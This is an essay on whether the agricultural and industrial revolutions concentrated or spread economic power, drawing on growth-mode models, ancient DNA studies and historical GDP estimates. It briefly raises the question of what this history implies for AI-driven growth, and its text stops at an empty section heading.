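# Whether the agricultural and industrial revolutions concentrated economic power or spread it

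## Growth modes and how to measure economic power

The agricultural revolution began roughly 10,000 years ago, when some groups of foragers took up farming. The industrial revolution began in Britain in the eighteenth century. After each of them, the world economy grew far faster than before. Some people took up farming thousands of years before others, and some industrialized decades before others. Scholars disagree about whether this early start gave the first farmers and the first industrialists a lasting hold on the world's economic power, or whether the new way of producing spread until their lead stopped mattering.

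The answer also matters for predictions about AI. Some economists and AI researchers expect machines that can do human mental work to speed up growth again, perhaps by a large factor. If faster growth favours whoever starts first, the next acceleration might leave a single country or company in charge. But if early leads in the agricultural and industrial revolutions faded, anyone who predicts that outcome has to explain why the next acceleration would be different.

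### Hanson's three exponentials

Much of the vocabulary for this subject comes from the economist Robin Hanson. A growth mode is a long period in which the world economy doubles at a roughly steady pace, and the doubling time is the number of years one doubling takes. A transition is the change from one growth mode to a faster one.

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, asked whether a few exponential growth modes could reproduce all of economic history. The May 2000 revision uses 54 estimates of world output, the earliest for two million BC. Nobody measured output for most of that period, so the economic historian Brad De Long inferred it from population. He reasoned that people in the distant past mostly lived near subsistence, which would make output roughly proportional to population. Hanson used De Long's series but replaced the oldest entries with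 newer population estimates, based partly on genetics.

Hanson then fitted the series with a sum of exponential terms, each with its own fixed doubling time. The slowest term starts out far larger than the others and dominates for a very long time, until a faster one overtakes it. A sum of four terms had an average error of 1.8 percent, compared with 10 percent for the best single curve of ever-accelerating growth. One of the four terms, with a doubling time of 58 years, matched no recognisable way of life. Hanson suspected that it was there only because a plain sum cannot produce a changeover as slow as the industrial one.

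So he tried a second form, which economists call a constant elasticity of substitution:

C(x, y, a) = (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a)

Here x is the old economy, y is the new one, and a sets how abruptly the second takes over from the first. At a = 1 the formula is the ordinary sum. For very large a the economy jumps at once to whichever term is bigger, and as a approaches zero the changeover becomes indefinitely long. The best fit put a at 2.4 for the move from foraging to farming and at 0.094 for the move to industry. Hanson's explanation is that farming competed with foraging for the same land and labour, whereas farming and industry helped each other because better farming freed workers for factories and factories improved farming. Three terms were now enough, with an average error of 1.7 percent. But the estimated doubling time of the industrial mode had dropped from 15 years to 6.3, and industry would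 not outweigh the older economy until 2020.

The round numbers people usually quote come from Hanson's 2008 IEEE Spectrum article, *Economics Of The Singularity*. Its foraging figure follows from the growth of about 10,000 protohumans into about 4 million humans over two million years, a 400-fold increase, or between eight and nine doublings.

| Growth mode | Doubling time, sum of four terms (Hanson) | Doubling time, second form (Hanson) | Doubling time, 2008 article (IEEE Spectrum) |
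|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 230,000 years | 224,000 years | about 250,000 years |
| Farming | 860 years | 909 years | about 900 years |
| Unnamed | 58 years | no such term | no such term |
| Industry | 15 years | 6.3 years | about 15 years |

On the 2008 figures, farming grew about 250 times as fast as foraging, and industry grew 60 times as fast as farming. Hanson infers that another transition of the same kind would shorten the doubling time to between a week and a month. This inference is weaker than it looks because it depends on the starting doubling time. Hanson's range follows from a doubling time of 6.3 years, which depends on the choice of formula. Dividing 15 years by the same growth ratios gives a range of three weeks to three months.

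Hanson's interpretation of growth modes is probably the most useful part of his paper for understanding the distribution of power. Many industries grow faster than the economy around them, and nearly all slow down once the size of that economy limits them. Very rarely, a sector doesn't slow down, and the whole economy ends up growing at its pace. On this account, a new growth mode exists in a small sector long before it shows in total output, and the distribution of power depends heavily on who owns that sector and whether anyone else can build one. Hanson's own candidate for the seed of the industrial mode is science. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output still took around a century to double. He suggests, "though only weakly", that the underlying change was that knowledge came to spread through networks of specialists who write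 things down, instead of through the slow movement of seeds and tools from place to place. If that is right, easier copying helped make industry grow fast.

A head start can also be measured in doublings, by dividing the first mover's lead in years by the new mode's doubling time. A thirty-year lead is a thirtieth of a doubling in the farming mode and two doublings in the industrial mode. It would be 360 doublings in a mode that doubled every month. A lead of the same length is therefore more dangerous in a faster mode, but the length of leads can change, and Hanson thinks first movers gained less from each transition than from the one before.

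### The case for continuous acceleration

A rival account of the same history has no modes in it. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, started from the fact that an idea costs the same to invent however many people go on to use it. Suppose each person has the same small chance of inventing something. Technology then improves at a rate proportional to population. Suppose also, with Malthus, that population rises until it reaches what the available technology can feed. Together the two assumptions give

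(growth rate of population) = g·p / (1 − α)

where p is population, g is inventive productivity per person, and α is the weight of labour in production. Twice as many people means growth that is twice as fast. Growth of this sort, in which the percentage rate itself keeps rising, is called superexponential.

Kremer found the expected pattern in world population. It grew by 0.037 percent a year between 10,000 BC and the year 1, and by 0.073 percent a year from then until 1600. The doubling time fell from about 1,900 years to 950, so the growth rate doubled well before industrialization. These rates are still compatible with Hanson's model, in which farming becomes the largest term only shortly after 5000 BC and foraging dominates much of the slower period. From 5000 BC to the year 1, Kremer's population figures give growth of about 0.07 percent a year, almost the same rate as afterwards.

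David Roodman, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, built a statistically more careful version. In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, which reached a public preprint server only in May 2026, Roodman (2020) lets the growth rate vary with world output y as s·yᴮ, plus a term for depreciation and a random shock at every moment. If B is zero, growth is exponential. If B is positive, each doubling tends to come sooner than the last, and output reaches infinity at a finite date. Roodman's preferred estimate of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. At that value, a doubling of world output raises the growth rate by nearly half. Run forward from 2019, the model puts the median date of infinite output at 2047. Roodman does not believe in infinite output, but takes the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than two centuries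 of fairly even growth suggest, and could either shoot upward or collapse.

Roodman also objects to the economics of Hanson's model. In a sum of exponentials, every term is present from the beginning, so the model implies that industrial growth was already under way among ape-like ancestors two million years ago, only too small to notice. That is hard to believe as literal history. A defender of growth modes can answer that the sum is a convenient way to describe the curve and that the transitions had separate causes, but then the formula does not explain the transitions.

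Roodman's model fits poorly where a believer in distinct growth modes would expect it to. Output exceeded the model's predictions by a growing margin in 1820, 1870 and 1913, and growth since 1960 has fallen short of them. A report by Open Philanthropy gives a decent explanation for the shortfall. From about 1880 richer people began to have fewer children, so more output no longer meant more inventors, and growth has been roughly constant since about 1900. The industrial revolution is harder to explain, because smooth acceleration with random shocks does not predict such an abrupt change in growth.

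### What the premodern data can settle

Both accounts rely on much the same population estimates for the distant past, and those estimates are unreliable. Guinnane (2021), in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, traced them to the *Atlas of World Population History* (McEvedy and Jones, 1978). Kremer and Roodman both use the atlas, as did Angus Maddison, whose estimates of past output are the standard ones. Guinnane concludes that the atlas offers little more than guesses for most countries before 1500. Its compilers gave 35 percent of countries the same growth figure for the entire first millennium. They also set world population in the year 1 about 100 million below the accepted figure for the year 1000 because, they explained, it "fits better" on the exponential curve that they thought everyone agreed on.

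Kremer's estimate of world population in the year 1 is 170 million. Raising it by half, to 255 million, almost eliminates the acceleration in growth, which becomes about 0.042 percent a year before the year 1 and about 0.047 percent from then to 1600. Roodman tested for errors in the ancient data by moving all the estimates up or down together, with the widest margins for the oldest, and B stayed between 0.49 and 0.62. But this test cannot detect an error in one pivotal year, or a series that its compilers shaped to match their expectations.

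The researcher Ben Garfinkel made the most direct case against continuous acceleration in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020). He went through the available series, including archaeological ones that economists had not used, and found almost no evidence that growth before the industrial revolution had sped up in step with the size of the economy. As far as he could tell, Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BC go back to one speculative paragraph in an older book. When Garfinkel fitted the population data up to 1700, the exponent corresponding to B was between −0.2 and 0.5, a range that includes plain exponential growth. He argues that a single jump around the industrial revolution fits the evidence at least as well as continuous acceleration does.

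In the discussion under Garfinkel's essay, the AI researcher Paul Christiano accepted that the figure for the year 1 is too uncertain to rely on. But he argued that if the old data are that unreliable, they cannot support three exponentials either. He said a model with three modes has more free parameters and fits the comparatively good data since 1500 terribly. He thought people believe in sudden revolutions mainly because historians have always told the story that way. Garfinkel answered that nobody should expect a messy changeover to look like the sum of two exponentials, especially when crops from the Americas were increasing the Old World's population at the same time. He also thinks foraging, farming and industrial societies grow in such different ways that it would be no surprise if they grew at different speeds. Among the alternatives, he favours a looser model than Hanson's, in which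 growth in each era was erratic under a rough ceiling.

Christiano seems to be right that the bad data weaken Hanson's case as much as Kremer's. In his blog post *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson concedes that the evidence on foragers and early farmers is "pretty poor". *Additive Growth* (Philippon 2023) offers a third reading, finding that productivity rises by constant amounts, not constant percentages, and that these amounts increased around 1650, 1830 and 1930. The evidence supports only a fairly modest conclusion, that growth was extremely slow among foragers, faster after farming, and very much faster after industry. Whether the pace was steady between these transitions is unknown.

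### If there were no distinct modes

If Kremer and Roodman are right anyway, the idea of a first mover is less clear-cut, because there is no new mode to enter, only a position further along the same curve. The two revolutions would be steeper stretches of a single process rather than two trials of one experiment. The value of a ten-year lead would also rise gradually all the time, so it could become dangerous without a third transition.

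Size would also matter more. In Kremer's model, the larger of two isolated populations grows faster simply because it is larger, so its lead widens. Kremer tested this with a natural experiment. At the end of the last ice age, rising seas cut the Old World, the Americas, Australia and Tasmania off from one another. By 1500 their technology ranked in order of land area, and the Old World had 4.85 people per square kilometre, against 0.36 in the Americas and 0.026 in Australia. Chance alone would produce that ranking one time in 24. The test is weak, because there were only four regions and they also differed in climate, crops and animals, but the result matches the model's prediction.

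Kremer adds that once technology can pass between countries, even after a long delay, a bigger population need not bring faster growth. Belgium, for example, is rich because it can use what other people invented. This qualification matters more here than the ranking does. Whether growth accelerates continuously or comes from Hanson's fast sector, the practical question is how easily others can copy the leader, so historical evidence on copying is useful under either account.

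### Kinds of economic power and who might hold them

"Economic power" can mean at least three things. An actor's world share is its output divided by world output. Income per person is output divided by population, and it is a poor guide to weight in the world. Belgium, for example, has a high income per person but a tiny world share. Control over others is the ability to make them do what they would otherwise refuse to do, through force, debt or command of something they cannot do without. A large world share helps an actor pay for control but does not guarantee it.

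A country's output can grow while its share of world output, and so its relative economic power, shrinks. Suppose a country produces 10 units in a world that produces 100. Over some period it doubles its output to 20, while everyone else triples theirs from 90 to 270. World output is now 290, and the country's share has fallen from 10 percent to just under 7 percent. If its population has not changed, its people are on average twice as rich as they were.

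Concentration means a lasting rise in the world share of one actor or a small group. Diffusion means the spread of techniques to people who did not invent them. The two can happen together, since followers may spend decades adopting a technique while the leader, who adopted it earlier and uses it better, keeps pulling ahead. The spread of a machine or a crop therefore does not by itself show that economic power spread.

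Measuring economic power also requires choosing whether to count the share held by a lineage, a state, a region or a firm. A lineage, meaning a population and its descendants, can come to fill a continent without ever acting together. A state can tax and make war. A region such as Western Europe can produce a large part of world output while its states fight one another. A firm's share of world output is best measured by its value added, which is its sales minus its purchases from suppliers. Sales alone include those purchases, and market value is a price put on future profits.

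The extreme case is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to permit complete world domination. It is defined by control, so no particular share of world output amounts to it. A state with half of world output might be unable to coerce a poorer rival with nuclear weapons, and a much smaller economy could in principle dominate the rest if it alone had an overwhelming weapon.

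Three measurements together show how far an early start concentrated economic power. The first is how high the first mover's share of the world economy rose, compared with its share before the transition and its share of world population. The second is how long the gain lasted, measured in economic doublings as well as years, because a century is a ninth of a doubling in the farming mode and nearly seven doublings in the industrial one. The third is how many others entered the new mode. A leader's share can shrink because the leader declined or because the rest of the world caught up, and only a count of the entrants distinguishes these cases.

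## Archaeology and ancient DNA: who gained from farming

Larson, Piperno and colleagues (2014), in *Current perspectives and the future of domestication studies*, count at least 11 regions where people independently domesticated plants or animals, some of them on continents that had no contact with one another. In most of these regions, domestication began either about 12,000 to 9,000 years ago, as the last ice age ended, or about 7,000 to 4,000 years ago.

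### One way of life, many beginnings

The earliest known farming began in the Fertile Crescent, an arc of land from the Jordan valley through south-eastern Turkey to western Iran. *Let's go fishing* (2021) dates the oldest cereals with physical marks of domestication to between 12,000 and 11,000 years ago. In Mexico people began to grow squash about 10,000 years ago and a plant resembling maize about 9,000 years ago, according to *Future-Proofing Agriculture* (2024), and South Americans domesticated their own squash at about the same time as the Mexicans. According to *Unravelling domestication* (2025), cultivation was changing two kinds of millet in northern China by 6,500 years ago and rice in central China around 6,000 years ago. South Asians had domestic rice 9,000 years ago, but according to *Dairying and the evolution and consequences of lactase persistence in humans* (2023), they depended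 fully on farming only after 4,000 years ago, when crops had reached them from western Eurasia and China. New Guinea, eastern North America and the African savannas belong to the later of the two periods.

Farming began in so many places that nobody could have held a world monopoly on it. The Fertile Crescent led Mexico by one or two thousand years, which is only one or two doublings at Hanson's rate for the farming mode, and Mexican farmers needed nothing from the Fertile Crescent to start. A monopoly within a region is harder to rule out, because somebody there farmed first and had neighbours within walking distance.

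Even these local leads built up slowly. Wild cereals scatter their ripe seeds, but domestication produced plants that keep them until harvest. Larson and colleagues report that this change took 2,000 to 4,000 years to complete in wheat, barley and rice, and that people cultivated wild cereals for many centuries before domesticated forms appeared. A village with slightly better barley would have had a small advantage over the next village, which had dozens of generations to get the seed.

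### Whether farmers moved or foragers copied

Farming can spread in two ways. In what archaeologists call demic diffusion, farmers raise more children than their land can support, and some of those children clear new land further out. In cultural diffusion, foragers learn to farm from farmers who live nearby. Both processes spread the technique, but only demic diffusion increases the first farmers' lineage as a share of the population.

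No single lineage of farmers took over the Fertile Crescent. Geneticists recovered DNA from 44 people who lived in the Middle East between 14,000 and 3,500 years ago. Archaeology's *Genomes Suggest Two Groups of First Farmers in Middle East* reports that the early farmers of the Zagros Mountains in western Iran were more closely related to the foragers of their own region than to the farmers of the southern Levant, roughly today's Israel and Jordan. The two farming populations differed genetically about as much as Europeans and East Asians do now. *The genetics of an early Neolithic pastoralist from the Zagros, Iran* (2016) describes the genome of a woman who lived in a goat-herding settlement about 10,000 years ago. She was genetically distinct from the early farmers of Anatolia, the Asian part of Turkey, who were mostly descendants of local foragers.

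Roger Matthews, an archaeologist who works in the Zagros, told Nature (as summarised in Archaeology) that local farming traditions there and in the Levant had no contact "for centuries if not millennia". That may be too strong for the region as a whole, since the early farmers of the Levant got about a third of their ancestry from people related to the Anatolians. But the groups stayed distinct for thousands of years and expanded in different directions. People related to the Anatolian farmers spread into Europe, those related to the Levantine farmers into East Africa, and those related to the Iranian farmers onto the Eurasian steppe and into South Asia.

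In Europe, by contrast, farming spread mostly through the migration of farmers. Archaeologists estimate its speed by plotting the oldest radiocarbon date for farming at each site against the site's distance from a likely starting point in the Near East. The slope gives a speed of about one kilometre a year, with a range of 0.6 to 1.3. At that pace, farming took about 3,000 years to cross 3,000 kilometres, which is more than three doubling times of the farming mode.

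The speed at which farming spread across Europe does not by itself show who spread it. LaPolice, Williams and Huber (2025), in *Modeling the European Neolithic expansion suggests predominant within-group mating*, simulated individual farmers and foragers who move, mate, compete for food and die on a map of Europe. Each year, every forager had a chance of taking up farming that rose with the share of farmers nearby. Within realistic limits, changing that chance hardly affected the speed of the advance but greatly affected the ancestry of the final population, so LaPolice and colleagues compared their simulations with the genomes of 618 people who lived in Europe between 8,500 and 5,000 years ago.

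In those genomes, farmer ancestry declines gradually with distance from Anatolia. A model matches this decline best when about one farmer in a thousand converts one forager to farming each year. If foragers instead joined only by having children with farmers, more than 98 percent of matings must have been within each group. At the estimated rate, conversion would have sped up the spread of farming by only half a percent.

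In the simulations, roughly tripling the low rate at which foragers copied farming pushed farmer ancestry below half across most of the map. This is probably because foragers took up farming at the edge of the advance, where there was free land ahead. Their children made up many of the next pioneers, so the original farmers' share of ancestry kept shrinking over a hundred generations or more. A lineage can therefore lose most of its gain from a new technique even when its own members do nearly all the early spreading.

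LaPolice and colleagues found a wide range of conversion rates at which migration drove the spread of farming, yet the founding lineage still faded out a short distance from its origin. Genetic continuity in the Levant and the Zagros therefore shows that one lineage did not take over the region, but it does not show how much people moved. This complicates the inference geneticists drew from that continuity, that farming spread faster than farmers did.

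### How far farming peoples multiplied

Farmers gained mainly because the same land could feed far more farmers than foragers. In one version of their model, LaPolice and colleagues begin with farmers on 200 kilometres of a 3,000-kilometre strip and foragers on the rest, living at a twentieth of the farmers' density. The farmers therefore start with 7 percent of the land and 59 percent of the population. Farming spreads at a kilometre a year and reaches the far end after 2,800 years, by which time the strip's population has grown almost ninefold.

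That is about one doubling every 900 years, which is Hanson's figure for the farming mode. The match is partly luck, because an advance at constant speed adds people at a constant rate, not exponentially, and Europe is not a strip. Still, it suggests that a good part of the apparently steady growth in the farming era could have come from farmers settling new land without improving how they farmed.

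Between 6500 and 4000 BC, farmers' ancestry replaced 70 to 100 percent of the earlier ancestry across most of Europe, according to earlier research summarised in *Lasting Lower Rhine-Meuse forager ancestry shaped Bell Beaker expansion* (Olalde, Altena and colleagues, 2026). Some foragers joined farming communities as individuals. *Postmarital residence rules and transmission pathways in cultural hitchhiking* (2024) describes people of very recent forager ancestry buried in early farmers' cemeteries in central Europe, usually with farmers' grave goods and rites.

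From 112 genomes, Olalde and colleagues found that people in the wetlands and river valleys of the Netherlands, Belgium and western Germany kept about half their forager ancestry for 3,000 years longer than most Europeans did. Their farmer ancestry came largely from women who joined the local communities. Farmers' numbers were decisive only where their crops grew well. The forager ancestry probably lasted here because the landscape did not suit the kind of farming that the first central European farmers brought, so the locals took up parts of it and ignored the rest.

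Farmers also expanded far from Europe. Bantu-speaking farmers began to spread from the border area of Nigeria and Cameroon between about 5,000 and 4,000 years ago, and their descendants came to occupy most of the southern half of Africa, displacing or absorbing many of the foragers there. Austronesian-speaking farmers left Taiwan for the Philippines about 4,000 years ago, and people speaking related languages eventually settled islands from Madagascar to New Zealand. In both expansions, a fairly small founding population had an enormous number of descendants, who lived in many independent communities.

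### First farmers who lost their place

The European farmers' gain did not last everywhere. From about 3000 BC, people with ancestry from the herders of the Eurasian steppe moved into central and northern Europe. Archaeologists associate them with Corded Ware, pottery decorated with cord impressions. Some of these migrants mixed with the wetland people of the lower Rhine and Meuse, who contributed 13 to 18 percent of the new population's ancestry. That population used bell-shaped pots called Bell Beakers, and its descendants later moved to Britain.

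*The Beaker phenomenon and the genomic transformation of northwest Europe* (Olalde, Brace and colleagues, 2018) estimates that newcomers had replaced at least 90 percent of the ancestry of Britain's first farmers, give or take 2 points, by the Middle Bronze Age. The study produced genomes from 400 ancient Europeans, 155 of them from Britain. None of the 51 British farmers from before the Beaker period showed steppe ancestry, but everyone sampled from after about 2450 BC had a large amount of it. One group of Y-chromosome lineages, which pass from father to son, was absent from 33 earlier men but present in more than 90 percent of 52 later ones. The 2026 study puts the replacement at 90 to 100 percent and traces most of it to the Rhine-Meuse region. The archaeologist Quentin Bourgeois remarks in an account by Leiden University (2026) that this region had developed on its own path for thousands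 of years before it had much influence elsewhere.

The sampling could exaggerate how sudden this was. If the locals cremated their dead while the newcomers buried theirs, the surviving skeletons would overrepresent the newcomers. But all the later Bronze Age samples still had steppe ancestry, and they came from many kinds of grave, from south-east England to the Western Isles of Scotland. A large population of unmixed locals is therefore unlikely to have survived.

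Farming reached Britain around 4000 BC. The lineage that brought it was dominant for about 1,500 years, less time than the economy took to double twice under the farming growth mode, before another lineage largely replaced it. Both groups already produced their own food, so a faster growth mode cannot explain the replacement. Olalde and colleagues left the cause open in 2018 and listed climate, disease, technology and social organisation among the things to investigate.

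Vanuatu, in the Pacific, has a comparable history. Its first settlers, who arrived about 3,000 years ago, spoke Austronesian languages and had almost entirely East Asian-related ancestry. Later migrants from islands near New Guinea brought the Papuan ancestry that predominates there today. The islanders still speak Austronesian languages, which shows that language, technique and ancestry can have different histories in the same place.

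### Large numbers without control

Output roughly followed population in the farming era, so a lineage's share of the population is a fair guide to its share of output. By this measure, farming concentrated output. The descendants of Anatolian farmers went from a small share of western Eurasia's population to a large one, and most of that gain came from the foragers' share.

No early farming society turned this growth into control over the others. The lineage had no capital, treasury or army, and Anatolia did not govern a village near Paris. In the Near East, too, there is little sign of organised conquest for a long time. *Is Inequality Inevitable?* (Hernandez-Lagos and Le Fur, 2026) reviews the archaeology and concludes that violent competition for resources was sporadic and small in scale before about 6500 BC, the date it gives for the first defensive wall, at Tell Maghzalia in northern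 Iraq. Jericho had a stone wall well before that, though archaeologists dispute whether it was built to keep out enemies or floods.

A lack of walls is poor proof of peace, and genomes are weaker evidence of domination than of migration. A village that paid tribute to its neighbour for three centuries would be genetically indistinguishable from one that paid nothing. A 90 percent genetic turnover could result from massacre, plague, or one group raising slightly more surviving children in every generation, and the final proportions would not show which. LaPolice and colleagues point out that DNA does not record behaviour, and a forager who "learns" farming in their model may be forced to.

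New pottery styles are an even less reliable sign of conquest. In 2018 Olalde and colleagues found that Bell Beaker pottery spread between Iberia and central Europe without significant migration, although it arrived in Britain with a new population. In the western Netherlands, people in settlements that adopted Corded Ware had hardly any steppe ancestry. The genetic evidence is also skewed, because warm climates destroy DNA and the best-sampled expansions are European. Farmers replaced foragers thoroughly in Europe, which may not be typical.

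### Why states came thousands of years later

A state could have turned farming into lasting control over others. The first states appeared in southern Mesopotamia and Egypt shortly before 3000 BC, some 6,000 years after farming began in the Fertile Crescent. That was long enough for the farming economy to double more than six times. The crops and herds that supported the Egyptian state had reached the Nile valley from the Levant only about 8,000 to 7,500 years ago, so one of the first two states arose in a region that had copied farming from another.

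The economists Joram Mayshar, Omer Moav and Luigi Pascali argue that to build a state, rulers need a crop they can take. They reject the traditional explanation, in which better farming produces more food than the farmers need and the surplus supports rulers, soldiers and priests. If population rises with the food supply, as Malthus held, higher productivity leaves no lasting surplus. Cereals ripen above ground at a predictable time and store well, so a tax collector knows when to come and what to look for. Farmers can leave many roots and tubers in the ground until they want them, and these crops rot soon after they are dug up. Mayshar, quoted in the University of Warwick's *Study sheds new light on the origin of civilisation* (2022), calls land that suits highly productive tubers "a curse of plenty", because it held back the formation of states. In the economists' data, hierarchy was more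 likely where cereals had a larger productivity advantage over tubers.

In *State formation across cultures and the role of grain*, Opie and Atkinson (2025) tested the argument on 868 cultures. They placed the cultures on a family tree of the world's languages and estimated the order in which grain, intensive farming and states appeared along its branches. They counted a society as a state if it had at least three levels of authority above the local community. Societies became states at an estimated rate of 0.07 with grain as the main crop and zero without it. Intensive farming, which gets more out of each field, doubled the rate at which states formed, but having a state made a move to intensive farming six times as likely. This fits the tax theory better than the surplus theory, because much of the extra production seems to have followed the state.

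Grain was not the main crop in 14 of the 90 states whose main crop is known, and ten of the 14 relied on roots or tubers. Most were in tropical Africa, and their people spoke languages of the Atlantic-Congo family, which includes the Bantu languages. Within that family, Opie and Atkinson found no connection between grain and states. Their tax data cover only 83 societies. Their family tree also treats crops and institutions as inherited, although neighbours borrow them from each other. Opie and Atkinson checked for this by assuming that the founders of the ten largest language families had none of these traits, and the associations remained.

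The tax theory explains where states arose better than when they arose. Farmers in the Near East had cereals from the beginning but lived without states for thousands of years. Part of the reason may be that a would-be ruler could get little out of people who were able to move elsewhere. Hernandez-Lagos and Le Fur divide early farming in the Fertile Crescent into a stage of expansion, from about 9600 to 6000 BC, when there was still unclaimed land, and a later stage of encroachment, when farming societies ran into one another. But the first states arose nearly 3,000 years after the unclaimed land ran out. Some economists suggest that a drying climate crowded people into river valleys during that time, which would have given rulers more people to tax and made it harder for those people to leave.

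### What houses reveal about early inequality

Inequality within farming societies can affect the balance of power between them, because an elite that can take part of the harvest can support soldiers. Archaeologists estimate inequality from the sizes of houses in a settlement, using the Gini coefficient, which is zero when all the houses are the same size and approaches one when a single household has nearly all the floor space. *Changes in agglomeration and productivity are poor predictors of inequality* (2025) compares ancient houses with modern property records and finds that, in preindustrial societies, differences in house size track differences in income but understate differences in wealth.

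The archaeologist Timothy Kohler and colleagues made house size well known as a measure of inequality in 2017, when they found greater inequality in ancient Eurasia than in ancient North America and Mesoamerica. *Five thousand years of inequality in the Carpathian Basin* (2025) summarizes one dataset in which house-size inequality in Eurasia began to rise about 2,500 years after the local start of farming, with no similar rise in the Americas. A common explanation is that families with ox-drawn ploughs could work far more land than families with hoes, so land became the scarce resource, and some families could accumulate it and pass it on. Warrior elites could then extend their control over territory.

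There is surprisingly little sign of rising inequality in the earlier period. Kerig, Crema and colleagues (2025), in *100 generations of wealth equality after the Neolithic transitions*, compared settlements from the 2,000 years before and the 2,000 years after farming became common in each of nine regions. Gini coefficients were typically between 0.2 and 0.3, and no region showed a robust change, though inequality tended weakly to rise once crops became common. The estimated change in western Asia is precise and close to zero, which is evidence that little changed there, but the Andes have too few houses to support a firm conclusion. They also found no clear match in time between the arrival of draught animals and greater inequality between houses, which does not fit the plough explanation well. But the study period ends before the Eurasian increase is supposed to begin, so that later increase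 could still be real.

Hernandez-Lagos and Le Fur took the 1,173 sites in a newer collection by Kohler and colleagues and sorted them by stage of development. In western Asia and Europe, average inequality rose from foraging to expansion and again to encroachment, when farmers began to crowd one another. In North America it rose and then fell, and in East and South Asia it fell at encroachment. They argue that elites share more of the harvest when an additional worker is worth more to them, whether for growing food, settling new land or fighting the neighbours. On this view, rivalry between societies could sometimes make each of them more equal. But the model can produce rising, falling or hump-shaped paths depending on local conditions, so its fit to several different histories is weak support. The sorting is also rough. A farming site counts as crowded if there is another known site within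 50 kilometres, so sites in well-excavated regions are more likely to be classed as crowded.

All these figures compare households in the same settlement. A village of identical small houses might have had to give half its grain to a town of identical large ones, yet both would have inequality scores close to zero. *Toward multiscalar measures of inequality in archaeology* (2025) develops measures of the gaps both between and within settlements, and warns that the results depend on how widely archaeologists group the houses and which sites they have dug.

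## Output estimates: how large the industrial leaders' share became

Ancient DNA, which can trace a population's descendants, cannot measure what they produced. The industrial era left better evidence of output, because governments and firms kept censuses, tax records, trade statistics and wage books. Economists use these records to estimate gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of the final goods and services a country produces in a year.

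### How economists estimate past output

Maddison (2003) built the standard series in *The World Economy, 1–2001 AD*. He first compared countries' output in 1990, converting it at purchasing power parities, the exchange rates at which the same sum buys the same goods everywhere. He then worked backwards from each country's 1990 level using estimates of its growth. Small errors in the growth rate compound over time. If growth between 1820 and 1990 is off by a tenth of a percentage point a year, the figure for 1820 is off by nearly a fifth.

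Maddison based his output estimates for the centuries before 1820 mainly on population and partly conjectural figures for income per person. He put Chinese income per person at 600 dollars, in 1990 prices, in 1500, 1600, 1700 and 1820. His estimate that China produced a third of world output in 1820 therefore mostly reflects its population, which was 37 percent of the world's.

Since Maddison's death in 2010, a team of scholars called the Maddison Project has updated the series. It decided against publishing margins of error. Bolt and van Zanden (2013) explain in *The First Update of the Maddison Project* that such margins would look objective but rest on subjective guesses about the underlying data, so they instead label each figure by its origin, from official statistics down to "guestimates".

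In a later chapter for the OECD, Bolt and van Zanden grade the data from 1 for official statistics to 4 for estimates that rely on a range of proxies. No region scores better than 3 for 1820. By 1870 Western Europe reaches 2, but South Asia and sub-Saharan Africa are still at 4. They also checked the series against independent studies that compare countries' incomes directly in some past year. Figures projected back from 1990 accounted for 65 percent of the variation in those comparisons. Figures based on newer prices, from 2011, accounted for only 57 percent and would have made Iraq the richest country in the world in 1820.

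Historical GDP estimates seem accurate enough to show the largest changes in countries' shares of world output. China's share fell from a third to less than a twentieth between 1820 and 1950, while an error of a fifth would move Britain's share in 1870 by less than two percentage points. Capital as Power's *The Known Unknowns of Historical GDP Estimates* argues, more pessimistically, that economists have no reliable historical figures even for Britain and the United States, so relative GDP in the distant past may be unknowable.

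The usual source for manufacturing is the economic historian Paul Bairoch, whose estimates begin in 1750 and include handicrafts as well as factory goods. Maddison complained that Bairoch's source notes were "frequently cryptic", often cited his own unpublished estimates, and were weakest for Asia and Latin America. Bairoch's early manufacturing shares for China and India are therefore the most doubtful.

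The table below gives percentages of the world total. The GDP figures are Maddison's, and those for 2008 come from his last update. The manufacturing figures follow Bairoch's series, as reproduced in Macmillan's *The Industrial Revolution and the Global Divide*. Western Europe includes Britain, and in the manufacturing figures it covers all of Europe except Russia. India means the whole subcontinent, except in the GDP figures for 1950 and 2008.

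| Measure and year | Britain | Western Europe | United States | China | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, 1700 | 2.9 | 21.9 | 0.1 | 22.3 | 24.4 |
| GDP, 1820 | 5.2 | 23.0 | 1.8 | 32.9 | 16.0 |
| GDP, 1870 | 9.0 | 33.0 | 8.8 | 17.1 | 12.1 |
| GDP, 1913 | 8.2 | 33.0 | 18.9 | 8.8 | 7.5 |
| GDP, 1950 | 6.5 | 26.2 | 27.3 | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| GDP, 2008 | 2.8 | 17.1 | 18.6 | 17.5 | 6.7 |
| Manufacturing, 1750 | 1.9 | 18.2 | 0.1 | 32.8 | 24.5 |
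| Manufacturing, 1800 | 4.3 | 22.5 | 0.8 | 33.3 | 19.7 |
| Manufacturing, 1860 | 19.9 | 46.2 | 7.2 | 19.7 | 8.6 |
| Manufacturing, 1880 | 22.9 | 53.7 | 14.7 | 12.5 | 2.8 |
| Manufacturing, 1900 | 18.5 | 53.2 | 23.6 | 6.2 | 1.7 |

### Britain's peak

Britain's share of world manufacturing peaked at about 23 percent around 1880, when it had roughly 2.5 percent of the world's people. The United States overtook Britain before 1900. Britain's share of world GDP peaked much lower, at about 9 percent around 1870. By then the American economy was about the same size as Britain's, and in 1913 it was 2.3 times as large.

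Britain did not have the world's largest economy in any year for which Maddison gives figures. In 1870 India produced a third more than Britain, and China nearly twice as much. China was still slightly ahead of Britain in 1913, and by the time Britain passed it, the United States was far ahead of both. Adding the rest of the British Empire would raise Britain's 1870 share of world output to about 24 percent, but half of that total was India's output.

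Britain led the other large economies in output per person for much of the nineteenth century. On Maddison's figures, the United States caught up in the early 1900s. Bolt and van Zanden moved the date to about 1880 because a direct comparison for 1907–09 had put American output per person 26 percent above Britain's. The date moved by some twenty years even though these are two of the best-documented economies in the world.

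Between 1870 and 2001, British output grew twelvefold, but Britain's share of world output fell by almost two thirds because industry had spread and other economies grew faster. By 2008 Britain's share was about what it had been in 1700. It had stayed above its 1820 level for more than 130 years, until some time after 1950, but world output doubled only about three times between 1820 and 1950.

### More people or more output per person

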